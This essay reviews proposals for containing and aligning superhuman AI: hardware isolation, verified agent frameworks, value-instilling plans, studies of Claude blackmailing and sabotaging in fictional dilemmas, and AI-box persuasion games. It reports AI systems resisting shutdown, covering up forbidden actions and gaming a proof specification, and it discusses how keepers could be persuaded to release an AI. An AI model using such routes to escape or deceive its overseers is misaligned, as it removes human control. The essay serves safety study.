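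Conitzer warns that training may produce a system that seems to follow its objective while people evaluate it and does something else later. This could also happen with any practical version of BoMAI. The theorem concerns an ideal reasoner that maximises the current episode's reward by definition, whereas developers of a neural network can only train it and try to find out what objective it has learned.

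### Isolation in hardware

An advantage of stronger containment is that nobody needs to know the system's goals. Companies often run programs under a hypervisor, which is software that controls what each program on a machine can reach. The hypervisor usually shares processors with those programs, and traces left in the shared circuits can reveal what it is doing. *GUILLOTINE* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes a stronger design that starts by giving the hypervisor and the model separate processors, to keep a malicious model from studying its containment in this way.

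The model's processors have no physical connection to the hypervisor's memory. The hypervisor's processors can pause the model, read and change its memory, or cut its power. To use a network or a disk, the model leaves a request in a shared area of memory, and the hypervisor decides whether to carry it out. The hardware also prevents the model from creating new executable code, in case it tries to improve itself. If something goes wrong, the keepers can choose among six levels of isolation:

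| Level | What happens to the model |
|---|---|
| Standard | It can receive any input and send any output through the hypervisor |
| Probation | The hypervisor restricts inputs or outputs, or keeps fuller records |
| Severed | It loses all inputs and outputs but stays on for inspection |
| Offline | All processors lose power, and switches disconnect the cables |
| Decapitation | Switches damage the cables, so that someone has to replace them |
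| Immolation | Fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the equipment |

Seven administrators oversee the machine. Five must agree to relax its isolation, but three can tighten it. To gain more freedom, a model would therefore have to persuade five administrators. It would also need five to stop the others from tightening the isolation, since any three can do so. The hypervisor can tighten the isolation by itself but never relax it. If the hypervisor loses contact with the administrators' console, the machine goes offline.

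Mickens and colleagues assume that the hardware, the hypervisor and the emergency switches all work as designed. They also assume a trustworthy detector of bad behaviour, which they leave to others to build. That is a large omission, since a model at the standard level may send any output until the detector or an administrator intervenes. Their design covers models in use, not in training. They want the hypervisor to be simple enough for engineers to verify, but they offer no proof that the whole system would contain a model. They also concede that their discussion is speculative, because no AGI existed when they wrote.

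### A proof about the walls

AI agents act through a framework, which is ordinary software that turns a model's output into actions such as reading a file. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) prove that the framework produces only effects that a written policy allows, whatever actions the model selects. The framework accepts only actions from a fixed menu, and the proof assumes that the model may select any of them in any order. The proof covers only the framework and establishes nothing about the model itself.

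They do this with two descriptions of the framework, a simple one and a detailed one. They first prove that the simple version always follows the policy. Then they prove that both versions start in matching states and that every step the detailed version can take matches a step of the simple one. The detailed version therefore also follows the policy, however many steps it takes. A program called Dafny checks the proofs.

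Moon and Varshney tried this on PocketFlow, a very small framework with four kinds of action. Their policy lets an agent read files only in its own folder, use only tools on an approved list and take only a limited number of steps. A request for a file outside the folder fails regardless of what generated it. The guarantee does not weaken as models become more capable, because the proof makes no assumptions about the model's capability.

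The guarantee holds only if every effect the agent can have on the world goes through the menu. It doesn't cover faults in the operating system, the hardware or the software that runs the framework. Because of such faults, Moon and Varshney recommend putting an ordinary sandbox around the verified framework, and they mention a Linux flaw that went unnoticed for nearly a decade. The menu must also be narrow. If it includes an action such as "run any command", the policy can rule out almost nothing.

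A proof can also succeed because the policy is empty. Moon and Varshney had AI models write the specifications and proofs, using a standard template for the policy. One of their two test programs didn't fit the template. When the AI could see that program's code, it left the relevant record blank, so a rule about everything in the record was true only because the record was empty. Dafny accepted the proof, and the specification passed all three checks meant to catch bad ones, even though the rule would have protected nothing.

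### What passes through the menu

Suppose the menu includes sending a message of up to 500 characters to the engineer on duty. The policy checks the recipient and the length, so the message "Valve 3 is safe to open" passes whether or not the valve is safe. If it isn't, the harm happens outside the framework, when the engineer reads the message and opens the valve. A proof that covered this harm would need descriptions of the valve, the engineer and what the engineer will do next, which the framework's software doesn't contain. Moon and Varshney say that truthfulness, deception and manipulation are outside the scope of their method.

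Limiting the actions an AI can take helps if people can recognise harm from the action itself, as with the dose limit on the hospital pump. A payment policy can limit the amount and require an approved supplier, but it can't establish whether anybody needed the goods. A policy can also stop an agent from sending secret files to an unknown address, but an approved recipient could still pass them on. Advice is much of what people would want from a superhuman AI, and a policy may be able to check only its length and recipient.

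The verified framework and BoMAI's sealed room therefore leave the same gap. BoMAI's operator eventually leaves the room, having seen whatever the screen displayed. The people containing the AI can close part of the gap by accepting only answers they can check, but this makes the AI less useful, as the previous section described.

### Where the guarantees could fail

More than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore in April 2025 to agree on priorities for AI safety research. The resulting *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue, Ong and colleagues, 2025) lists containment among the open problems in controlling AGI and superintelligence, alongside schemes for monitoring untrusted models. It describes the secure containment of risky systems as "a growing challenge" now that agents can use the internet, and calls for protection against threats from both inside and outside the contained environment.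 It suggests proving that containment measures meet precise specifications, but adds that current methods cannot give strong assurances about how the most advanced systems behave. The contributors evidently think containment is worth working on but far from solved. They took part as individuals and include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and one person listed under Musk's xAI.

The *Singapore Consensus* also cites the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby's principle that a control system must generally be at least as complex as the system it controls for safety guarantees to be possible. A superhuman AI would be far more complex than any tool people understand, so the principle would support Musk's claim if different threats from the AI called for different responses. A control system can be simpler when one response works against many threats. A tortoise's shell is much simpler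 than the animals that attack it, but it protects against bites, blows and falls in the same way. A framework that refuses everything outside its menu also uses one response for many threats. Ashby's principle is a more serious problem for keepers who have to judge the messages that the menu lets through, because each one may need a different response.

Every guarantee in this section depends on someone's description of the system and its surroundings, and a superhuman AI might find something the description leaves out. Cohen and colleagues list the ways information can travel. Mickens and colleagues rely on separate processors to prevent leaks. Moon and Varshney rely on a menu that covers every effect, and Conitzer relies on a list of dangerous capabilities. Yudkowsky and Soares would compare such lists to one an Aztec warrior might have made before the Spanish landed, which would have left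 out guns.

That is a good reason for doubt, but it is a stronger objection to some designs than to others. An AI might need an undiscovered physical effect to signal out of BoMAI's room during an episode, and it would have to produce that effect with a screen of text and the operator's body. It might need only a mistake in the design of a new and complicated chip to get out of Guillotine. Engineers often make such mistakes, and AI models are already good at finding similar ones in software, such as the bugs they found in Lean's kernel in 2026.

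Moon, Varshney and Conitzer recommend using several methods together. If three barriers each had a one in ten chance of failing, and failed independently, all three would fail together one time in a thousand. But the same AI would be working on all of them, and an insight that let it defeat one might let it defeat the others. A single employee with access to all three could also open them together. In the worst case, the barriers would always fail together, and the chance of all three failing would be one in ten, the same as for a single barrier.

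Keepers can test their descriptions by attacking the box themselves and repairing whatever they break. This works well as long as the attackers are about as capable as the system the box has to hold. If the system is far more capable, a month of failed attacks is much weaker evidence, just as a chess club's failure to find a flaw in an opening would not reassure a player about to face Stockfish. The tests would therefore be more reliable if each new system were only slightly more capable than the last one contained, and keepers could use the older systems to attack the new box. Conitzer's argument also requires gradual progress, which depends on how fast developers choose to go.

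## The case for good values, or for not building it

Musk, Yudkowsky and Soares all expect that people could not contain a superintelligence against its will. Musk concludes that people should give it good values, while Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that nobody should build it. Neither plan relies on containment, so all three have to explain what would protect people from an existing AI whose aims nobody has yet been able to check.

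### A curious machine that seeks the truth

Musk set out his plan for safe AI in July 2023, when he launched xAI. Fortune quoted him as saying that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking". Three years later he told The Economist that people should try to make AI care about humanity and want people to prosper, and that truth-seeking and curiosity mattered most for this. He cited no evidence beyond his own judgment.

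Musk had given fuller reasons in 2023, which Scott Alexander quotes in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Musk thought an AI that wanted to understand the universe would favour humanity, because a world with people is more interesting than one without, just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. He preferred this to programming morality into a machine, since somebody would have to decide whose morality to use. He also worried that a small error could make a machine with a precise idea of good pursue the opposite. Alexander replies that there is little evidence of such reversals, and that a curious AI could reverse in the same way and prefer dull things.

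The main objection is that an AI can be curious about people without wanting them to do well. Alexander writes that scientists are curious about fruit flies, but "this rarely ends well for the fruit ...". A curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. It might also learn all it wanted to know about happy people and turn to something else, as researchers did after building colonies of contented rats.

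Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Musk compares humans with the wrong alternative. Musk says that people are more interesting than rocks, but a superintelligence could compare them with anything else it might make from the same matter and energy. When Musk said that robots would be less interesting because they are all alike, Mowshowitz asked why the AI would not make them different. Musk also expects a curious AI to want to see where humanity goes, but Mowshowitz points out that this question is easiest to answer if humanity goes nowhere.

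Truth-seeking also doesn't guarantee good values, as one of Musk's own examples shows. He told Patel that physicists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union must have been truth-seeking, or their inventions would not have worked. But as Mowshowitz notes, those governments were content for physicists to care about launching rockets and leave the choice of targets to others. Someone can also seek the truth without telling it, as a poker player does when trying to work out the other players' cards while hiding their own.

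Yudkowsky and Soares go further in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, on their book's website. They expect a superintelligence that valued truth above all else to be lethal, because keeping people happy and free is not an efficient way to produce truths.

Musk's question about whose morality to use is fair, and Alexander shares his unease. But Alexander would start with an AI that follows orders. Its owner could order it to be curious, and order it to stop if it began dissecting people. If curiosity were the AI's basic aim instead, the owner could not rely on an order to stop it. Musk's plan therefore gives up control from the start and relies on a value that might not protect anyone.

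### Uncertain machines and maternal ones

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposes building machines without fixed aims. The machine he describes in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) tries to satisfy human preferences, starts out unsure what they are, and learns about them from what people do. *The Off-Switch Game*, an earlier paper by Russell and three colleagues, showed why such a machine might let people turn it off.

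Suppose a household robot is considering selling its owner's old car. It thinks there is a 70% chance that the owner would be pleased, which it values at 10, and a 30% chance that the owner would be upset, which it values at −20. If it sells the car at once, the expected value is

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1.

If the robot asks first, and the owner stops any upsetting sale, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 = 7. The robot therefore does better by leaving the decision, and the off switch, with the owner.

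This advantage shrinks as the robot learns. At 99% confidence, selling at once is worth 9.7 and asking is worth 9.9. If the owner makes the wrong decision 5% of the time, asking is worth about 9.4, so the robot does better by ignoring the owner. Yudkowsky calls this the problem of "fully updated deference". A superintelligence that had studied people closely might soon think it had nothing more to learn from them.

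Russell can answer that a machine which really knew what people wanted would not need an off switch. That is true if the machine is right, but one that was confidently wrong about what people wanted would resist being switched off in exactly the same way, and its owner might not be able to tell the two apart.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, proposed at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 that developers give AI something like maternal instincts. He thought efforts to keep AI submissive would fail once it was much more intelligent than people. His model was a baby and its mother, the only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. He admitted that he did not know how developers could give AI such instincts.

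Hinton's example is more encouraging for humans than Musk's chimpanzees, since it shows that a weaker party can do well if the stronger one cares about it. It doesn't show that the weaker party would be in charge. A crying baby can get its mother out of bed, but she decides where they live and what it eats. Babies also grow up and make their own decisions, which humans in an AI's care might never do. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, speaking at the same conference, disagreed with Hinton's framing and called for AI that preserves people's dignity and agency.

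### How well developers can instil values today

All of these plans require developers to put a chosen value into a machine and know that it is there. Alexander doubted in 2023 that they could. Developers reward behaviour that looks curious, but many aims produce the same behaviour during training. An AI that explored lost cities and sent probes to Neptune might be curious in the ordinary sense, or it might aim to know the position of every atom in the solar system, which would be easiest if the solar system were empty.

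xAI's own record is not encouraging. In July 2025, after the company had told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. Musk said it had been "too eager to please and be manipulated". Yudkowsky and Soares cite the episode as evidence that nobody can engineer exact desires into an AI. It is weak evidence for so broad a claim, though, because that instruction was only text that the model received ahead of each conversation. Retraining a model can change it more deeply.

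In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested how retraining affects a model's behavior. They gave versions of one older model, Claude Sonnet 4, different extra training and measured how often each version misbehaved in three kinds of fictional dilemma. In one, the model reads a company's emails and learns that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair. It can accept the shutdown or blackmail the employee. The other two tempt it to sabotage research or to frame somebody for a crime. The researchers measured the amount of training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

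| Extra training | Tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More examples of that kind | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Examples of an AI advising people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

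In the last row's examples, a person faces the temptation and the AI only gives advice, so the training looked quite unlike the test. It still worked as well as training on 28 times as much text that closely resembled the test. Most of the benefit came from having Claude rewrite each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

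Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. In their best version, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Similar improvements lasted through a later stage of reinforcement learning.

They also found that a good score can mislead. Anthropic had trained a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on dilemmas like those in the test, and it almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than the models that followed it. Training directly on a test may correct the behavior it measures without fixing the underlying problem.

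Some results suggest that a model may learn to play a role rather than acquire a value. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Even a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, answered differently when researchers asked what Claude believed than when they asked what it believed itself. In *Doesn't the Claude chatbot show signs of being aligned?*, Yudkowsky and Soares similarly guess that training changes a model's apparent preferences while a deeper drive to play characters remains, though they add that nobody can read an AI's mind to find out.

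*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) supports Alexander's point about training. In its experiment, models read different documents about how they should behave, then received identical training in good behaviour. They could still end up with different values, so examples of good conduct don't by themselves determine what a model will value. Developers can influence the result through what the model reads first.

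By December 2026, Anthropic's researchers were still having trouble with this. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team, which studies what happens inside models, had been investigating cases in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Checking models is also getting harder, because newer ones can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at reasoning this way than earlier Claude models.

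Kutasov and colleagues showed that good behaviour can carry over to an unfamiliar test, and Lindsey showed that it often doesn't, so the two findings are compatible. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives more reason for hope. In it, AI agents looked for training methods to reduce ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on tests the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

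But all ten faults had public tests, so the agents could measure their progress. Nobody has a comparable test for whether an AI would turn on people once it was strong enough to win. Yudkowsky and Soares think people would be unable to judge an AI's solution to that problem, and might not tell an honest proposal from a trap.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, is fairly content with present models but worried about future ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), he wrote that it was a close call whether he would rather trust what Claude 3 Opus would want on full reflection or what an average person would, but that he would probably pick Claude. When his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, saying that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according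 to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### Not building it

Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would kill everyone if its makers used "anything remotely like current techniques" (quoted from their book by Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas website). This does not rule out building one much later, with methods people understand. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international ban until then.

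They compare training with evolution to explain why present methods would fail. Early humans seemed to care about eating healthy food because their tastes led them to it on the savannah. The same tastes led their descendants to Oreos once people could make them. Training may likewise produce an AI that acts kindly wherever its developers have tested it. A superintelligence would invent new options, and the drives behind its kindness might then lead it to something other than kindness.

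The comparison leaves out that developers can invent unfamiliar situations, see what a model does and train it again, whereas evolution could not adjust human tastes in advance for Oreos. The advice experiment shows that this sometimes works. But handling a fictional office's emails is much closer to giving advice than to running the world, and nobody has tested a model across that larger gap.

Yampolskiy's case depends more on how long safeguards would have to last. He argues in *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024) that nobody has shown that people could control a superintelligence, and that those who want to build one should have to prove that they could. Their safeguards would also have to work forever. If the chance of a catastrophe were 1% every year, the chance of getting through a century without one would be 0.99^100, or about 37%. He would rather developers built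 narrow tools, each for a particular problem.

The 37% figure is based on the assumption that the risk never falls. If the risk were 1% in the first year and halved every year, the total risk would stay below 2% however long people waited. So Yampolskiy's argument is strong if AIs improve at least as fast as the safeguards, and much weaker if the safeguards catch up.

The best-known call for a ban is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published in October 2025. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The signatories included the AI researchers Hinton, Russell and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. Well over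 100,000 people later added their names. Musk, who had signed the institute's 2023 letter, was not among the prominent signatories.

Hinton and Russell support a ban and also propose values for the machine. These positions are compatible because the statement calls on developers to wait until they can build a superintelligence safely, and good values might be part of how they do it. Russell said the statement was a demand for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense.

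Musk answers all such calls by saying that nobody can stop AI. He told The Economist that, after his experience with OpenAI, it seemed to him that "all roads lead to acceleration". He also expects China to produce about four times as much electricity as the United States, which would let it run enormous numbers of AI chips whatever the US government decided.

This is persuasive about what one man can do, or one country. It is less persuasive about governments acting together. In the same interview, Musk wanted the American or Chinese government to limit the release of any dangerous model whose maker ignored the danger, so he evidently thinks that they can restrain a company. Bensinger concedes that a ban will not come about by default, but says that people can press their representatives for one and have no better option. (The section "Would companies and governments keep a capable AI contained?"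 looks at how likely they are to succeed.)

Musk's answer also weakens the case for his own plan. If nobody can stop other companies from building superintelligence, nobody can make them give it good values either. A kind and curious Grok would not remove the danger from a rival's AI with worse aims unless Grok was powerful enough to restrain that AI.

### Before anyone knows what it wants

Bostrom treats containment as a temporary supplement to work on a system's motives. He offers both camps a reason to want it. If developers are wrong about a system's motives, containment may give them a chance to find out.

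Musk's plan depends on that chance as much as any other plan does. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) uses the term "dangerous inputs" for situations in which an AI could succeed in going rogue. He would first make sure that an AI follows instructions on safe inputs, and he aims for it to behave well on the dangerous ones too. A weak AI is safe to test because it can do little harm, but testing a highly capable AI is safe only if something prevents it from succeeding in going rogue, and that largely means containment.

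Research on values already relies on containment. When Sonnet 4 attempted blackmail in a test by Kutasov and colleagues, the employee was fictional and the threat reached nobody. Had they used a real company and a working mail server, they would have discovered the fault by letting the model blackmail someone. Containment makes such a test safe but not conclusive, because a more capable model might, as Bostrom warned, recognise the pretence and behave well for that reason.

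A ban would reduce the need for containment but not remove it. Governments would have to draw a line below superintelligence, and developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. If a model turned out to be over the line, somebody would have to keep it isolated while officials decided whether to delete it. The *Statement on Superintelligence* also lets the prohibition end once scientists agree that development is safe, and much of their evidence would probably have to come from experiments on capable AIs. Yudkowsky and Soares would avoid experiments close to the line because humanity might not survive a single mistake there. They would rather wait, perhaps for decades, and have suggested finding ways to make people more intelligent first. If a ban that strict were fully enforced, nobody would have to contain a superintelligence.

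Containment may stop helping anyone who does build a superhuman AI just when they need it most. The essay *Returning to ARC* notes that even people who are hopeful about monitoring and control expect these methods to fail eventually, once humans without trustworthy advice can no longer recognise malicious behaviour even when it is pointed out. Nobody knows when this will happen, but different methods will probably fail at about the same time, and perhaps all of them before AI is broadly superhuman. Tests of an AI's values depend on the same human judgement, so past that point Musk would have to trust values that nobody could check. The only way to avoid this would be to stop sooner, which he says nobody can do.

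## Could people be talked into letting an AI out?

Most of the boxes described so far depend partly on people. An operator reads BoMAI's screen, and five of Guillotine's seven administrators can relax its isolation. Vinge and Chalmers both expected a superintelligence to get free by influencing such people. Musk seems to share the worry. On 19 October 2026 he wrote on X that many people could end up "one-shotted" by "super persuasive super intelligences", adding, "I might be one of them." According to EconoTimes' *Elon Musk Says Many Could Be 'One-Shotted' by Super Intelligences* (2026), he did not define "one-shotted" or say explicitly that he meant AI. In video games, to one-shot an opponent is to beat it with a single blow, so he presumably meant that one conversation could be enough to persuade someone.

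Narayanan and Kapoor, however, predicted that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests. The evidence comes from role-playing games with a handful of players and experiments on political opinion with thousands of participants.

### The AI-box games

In 2002 several people told Yudkowsky that they could safely keep an AI in a box because nothing it said could make them release it. He offered to play the AI himself in a private text chat lasting at least two hours. If the other player, the gatekeeper, had not decided to release the AI by the end, Yudkowsky paid a small sum. He played Nathan Russell in March for $10 and David McFadzean in July for $20, and both released the AI.

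After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote down rules for anyone who wanted to try it. The gatekeeper plays someone with sole authority over whether to release the AI. The gatekeeper may refuse for any reason or none, and may drop out of character, but has to keep talking until the time is up. The person playing the AI may say anything, true or false, but may not offer real money or make real threats. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing that the AI is released doesn't count. Afterwards, the players reveal only the outcome unless both agree to say more.

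Yudkowsky (2002) defended the secrecy on a mailing list, writing that people who read a transcript would say the argument would not have convinced them. He has a point, since the AI player might have tried something else on them. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking why a gatekeeper gave in. A gatekeeper might have yielded to an argument that a real AI could use, or might have thought that an AI victory would make people take the danger seriously.

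Other people then offered Yudkowsky thousands of dollars if he could talk them into releasing him. He played three of them, won the first game, lost the next two and stopped. Overall, he won both games played for trivial stakes and one of the three in which losing would cost the gatekeeper real money. This is consistent with people holding out better when giving in is expensive, but five games are far too few to establish it.

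Others have repeated the game with mixed results. In 2013 a LessWrong user called Tuxedage lost as the AI, then won against a different gatekeeper under stricter rules that required the gatekeeper to read and consider every message. By the end of that year Tuxedage had reported three wins and three losses. In 2015 pinkgothic reported another win for the AI player in *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)*. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a later game in which the gatekeeper, datawitch, had been certain of winning but gave in after about four hours to a housemate playing the AI, with no money at stake.

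### What the games can show

Yudkowsky wanted to refute people who said they could not imagine anything an AI might say to change their minds. A few losses are enough to do that. Some people who were sure they would hold out lost to a human player, and a far more capable persuader should do at least as well under the same rules.

The games are weak evidence of how often keepers would yield. Three of Yudkowsky's five gatekeepers released the AI, which even in a random sample would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. These gatekeepers were volunteers, and some were curious to see how he would do it. Games that the gatekeeper wins may also go unreported. In the discussion under datawitch's post, one reader says they won as gatekeeper but didn't write it up because the result seemed predictable. Tuxedage, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again!*, says that gatekeepers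 should win by default and that AI victories are the exception. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

A gatekeeper in the game also knows that letting the AI out will harm nobody. Other differences favour the gatekeeper. Datawitch points out that a real gatekeeper might have to hold out through eight-hour shifts for years. Under Yudkowsky's rules, the AI player doesn't win by persuading the gatekeeper to accept a blueprint that a real AI could use to escape, so the games don't test Vinge's "helpful advice".

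The rules also take away time, one of a real keeper's best defences. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player can declare that the week has passed. This lets the game finish in an evening, but it may have decided at least one result. SoundLogic, the gatekeeper who released Tuxedage, wrote afterwards that "after a fair bit of thought" the decision no longer seemed right. A laboratory could require a week's delay between a keeper's decision to release an AI and the release itself, during which the keeper could withdraw the decision. With that delay, SoundLogic might have kept the AI contained.

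### How persuasive current AI is

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides much better measurements of persuasion, though not of persuading people to let an AI out. It reports four experiments in which 6,923 people had 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI that was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

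| Human persuaders | Number | Points by which they moved people | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, researched them in advance and could win up to £1,000. After the AI beat them, they were coached by practising against it and seeing what it would have said in their place, but they still lost.

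Speed and length seem to explain much of the AI's advantage. It replied almost at once with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write about as slowly and briefly as the debaters, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The restriction cut the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to about 12, and conversations with more claims shifted people's views more, whether or not the claims were true. People whose conversations contained a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up.

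In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, a conversation with a professional fundraiser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and a conversation with the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. This counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, although giving away a few pence is a very mild example of acting against one's own interests.

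When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This would reassure a campaign's opponents more than an AI's keepers, who could release the AI before the effect faded.

### Arguing in passing

A contained AI might try to persuade its keepers gradually, while helping them with other things, rather than ask for its release. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a similar approach on 3,160 American voters. Participants first spent four weeks getting used to a chatbot built for the study. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an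 ordinary chatbot during those weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The rest used an ordinary chatbot throughout.

The eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted it by 0.36. The researchers also worked out what this would mean in a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month. Covert argument would have moved about 1% of voters in the intended direction, and the margin of error on that figure includes zero. The open conversation would have moved 21%. (These are shares of people, so they are not comparable with Hackenburg and colleagues' points, which measure how strongly people agree.)

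Part of the reason is that about 40% of the people in the covert group never had a conversation that mentioned the subject, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. But even those who did hear the arguments moved only about a fifth as far as people in the open conversation. A passing remark apparently persuades much less than a sustained argument. People also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

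This is mildly good news for keepers, because it suggests that an AI would do better by arguing openly, and a keeper can recognise an open argument and end the conversation. But Velez and colleagues told their chatbot to be restrained, and an AI trying to get out would not have to be. Keepers also spend their working day on the AI itself, so its release would come up far more often than basic income does in ordinary life.

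### From an opinion to a broken rule

Suppose a keeper rates the statement "We should release this AI today" at 5 out of 100 and would open the box only at 90. A shift of 13 points, roughly what the AI achieved in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, would raise the rating to 18, and the box would stay closed. Unlike a trained keeper, the people in those experiments had no instructions to hold firm, no warning that the AI might be dangerous and nothing to lose by changing their minds.

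Measuring persuasion by the average shift can also make keepers look safer than they are. If 200 people can each open the box alone, the AI needs to find only the most persuadable of them, and the average over all 200 is a poor guide to how easily that person could be persuaded.

Older experiments on trained staff bear more directly on this question. In a study the psychiatrist Charles Hofling published in 1966, an unknown caller claiming to be a doctor told 22 nurses, one at a time, to give a patient twice the maximum dose on a drug's label. Hospital rules forbade taking such orders by telephone, but 21 of the nurses set out to obey before an observer stopped them. In 1977 Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson tried a similar experiment with a familiar drug and let the nurses talk to colleagues as they normally would. Only 2 of 18 were ready to give the overdose.

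The caller in Hofling's experiment relied on a doctor's authority rather than argument. A boxed AI would have no such authority at first, but its keepers might grant it some after it had been nearly always right for a year. Rank and Jacobson changed both the drug and the nurses' chance to consult, so their result does not show which change protected the patients.

A reader of datawitch's post compares containing an AI to running a prison, where inmates try to win over staff all the time and hardly ever get out. Another reader replies with a list of recent escapes. Both can be right, since escapes can be rare and still happen. Prisoners are also no cleverer than their guards on average, so prisons show that ordinary staff can resist ordinary people, but an AI's keepers would need to resist something cleverer than themselves.

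### Three keepers and one argument

The obvious precaution is to require several keepers to agree before letting the AI out. Yudkowsky suggested this variant of his game in 2002 but left it for others to try. If three keepers must all consent, and the AI has an independent one-in-ten chance of persuading each, its chance of persuading all three is 0.1³, or one in a thousand, as with the three independent barriers described earlier.

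Their decisions would be independent if each keeper's weakness were a private matter, such as a bad night's sleep. They are not independent if all three hear the same argument, because some arguments are much better than others. Suppose that in one attempt out of ten the AI finds an excellent argument, which persuades each keeper with probability 0.91, and that the rest of the time it persuades each with probability 0.01. Each keeper taken alone still yields one time in ten:

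0.1 × 0.91 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.1.

But the chance that all three yield is now

0.1 × 0.91³ + 0.9 × 0.01³ ≈ 0.075,

about 75 times as high as before. Adding more keepers helps surprisingly little. Ten independent keepers would all yield once in ten billion attempts, whereas ten who heard the same argument would all yield about 4% of the time.

The AI may also get more than one attempt. Even if three independent keepers reduce the chance of each appeal succeeding to one in a thousand, an AI that made a fresh appeal every day would have about a 31% chance of succeeding within a year (1 − 0.999^365). That estimate is probably too high, since people who have refused for a month are likely to go on refusing, but it shows that a small risk per attempt can become a large one if the AI can keep trying.

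Keepers can become more independent if they rely on different evidence. One might talk to the AI, a second might see only its test results, and a third, whose existence the AI does not know about, might read the conversations a week later. An argument well suited to the first keeper may then not persuade the others. This arrangement works best if the keepers vote before they confer. Once they talk, a convinced keeper can repeat the AI's case to the rest, although colleagues can also talk each other out of a mistake, as the nurses in Rank and Jacobson's study may have done.

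### Short answers and keepers without keys

Keepers can also limit what the AI says to them. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed their AI down, it lost its lead over the best humans, which suggests that strict limits on length and speed are worthwhile. It would still have been about as persuasive as a coached champion debater, though, and a superhuman AI might do more with 50 words than any current model. Restricting the AI to yes-or-no answers leaves much less room for persuasion, but even a single yes or no can be bad advice, as explained in the section on sealed AIs.

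A stronger measure is to make sure that the people who talk to the AI cannot release it. Under Yudkowsky's rules, the gatekeeper alone decides whether to release the AI, so one conversation can be enough. If the operator lacks that power, the AI stays contained even if it convinces the operator completely. It would then have to persuade somebody else through the operator, who is probably a worse advocate than the AI.

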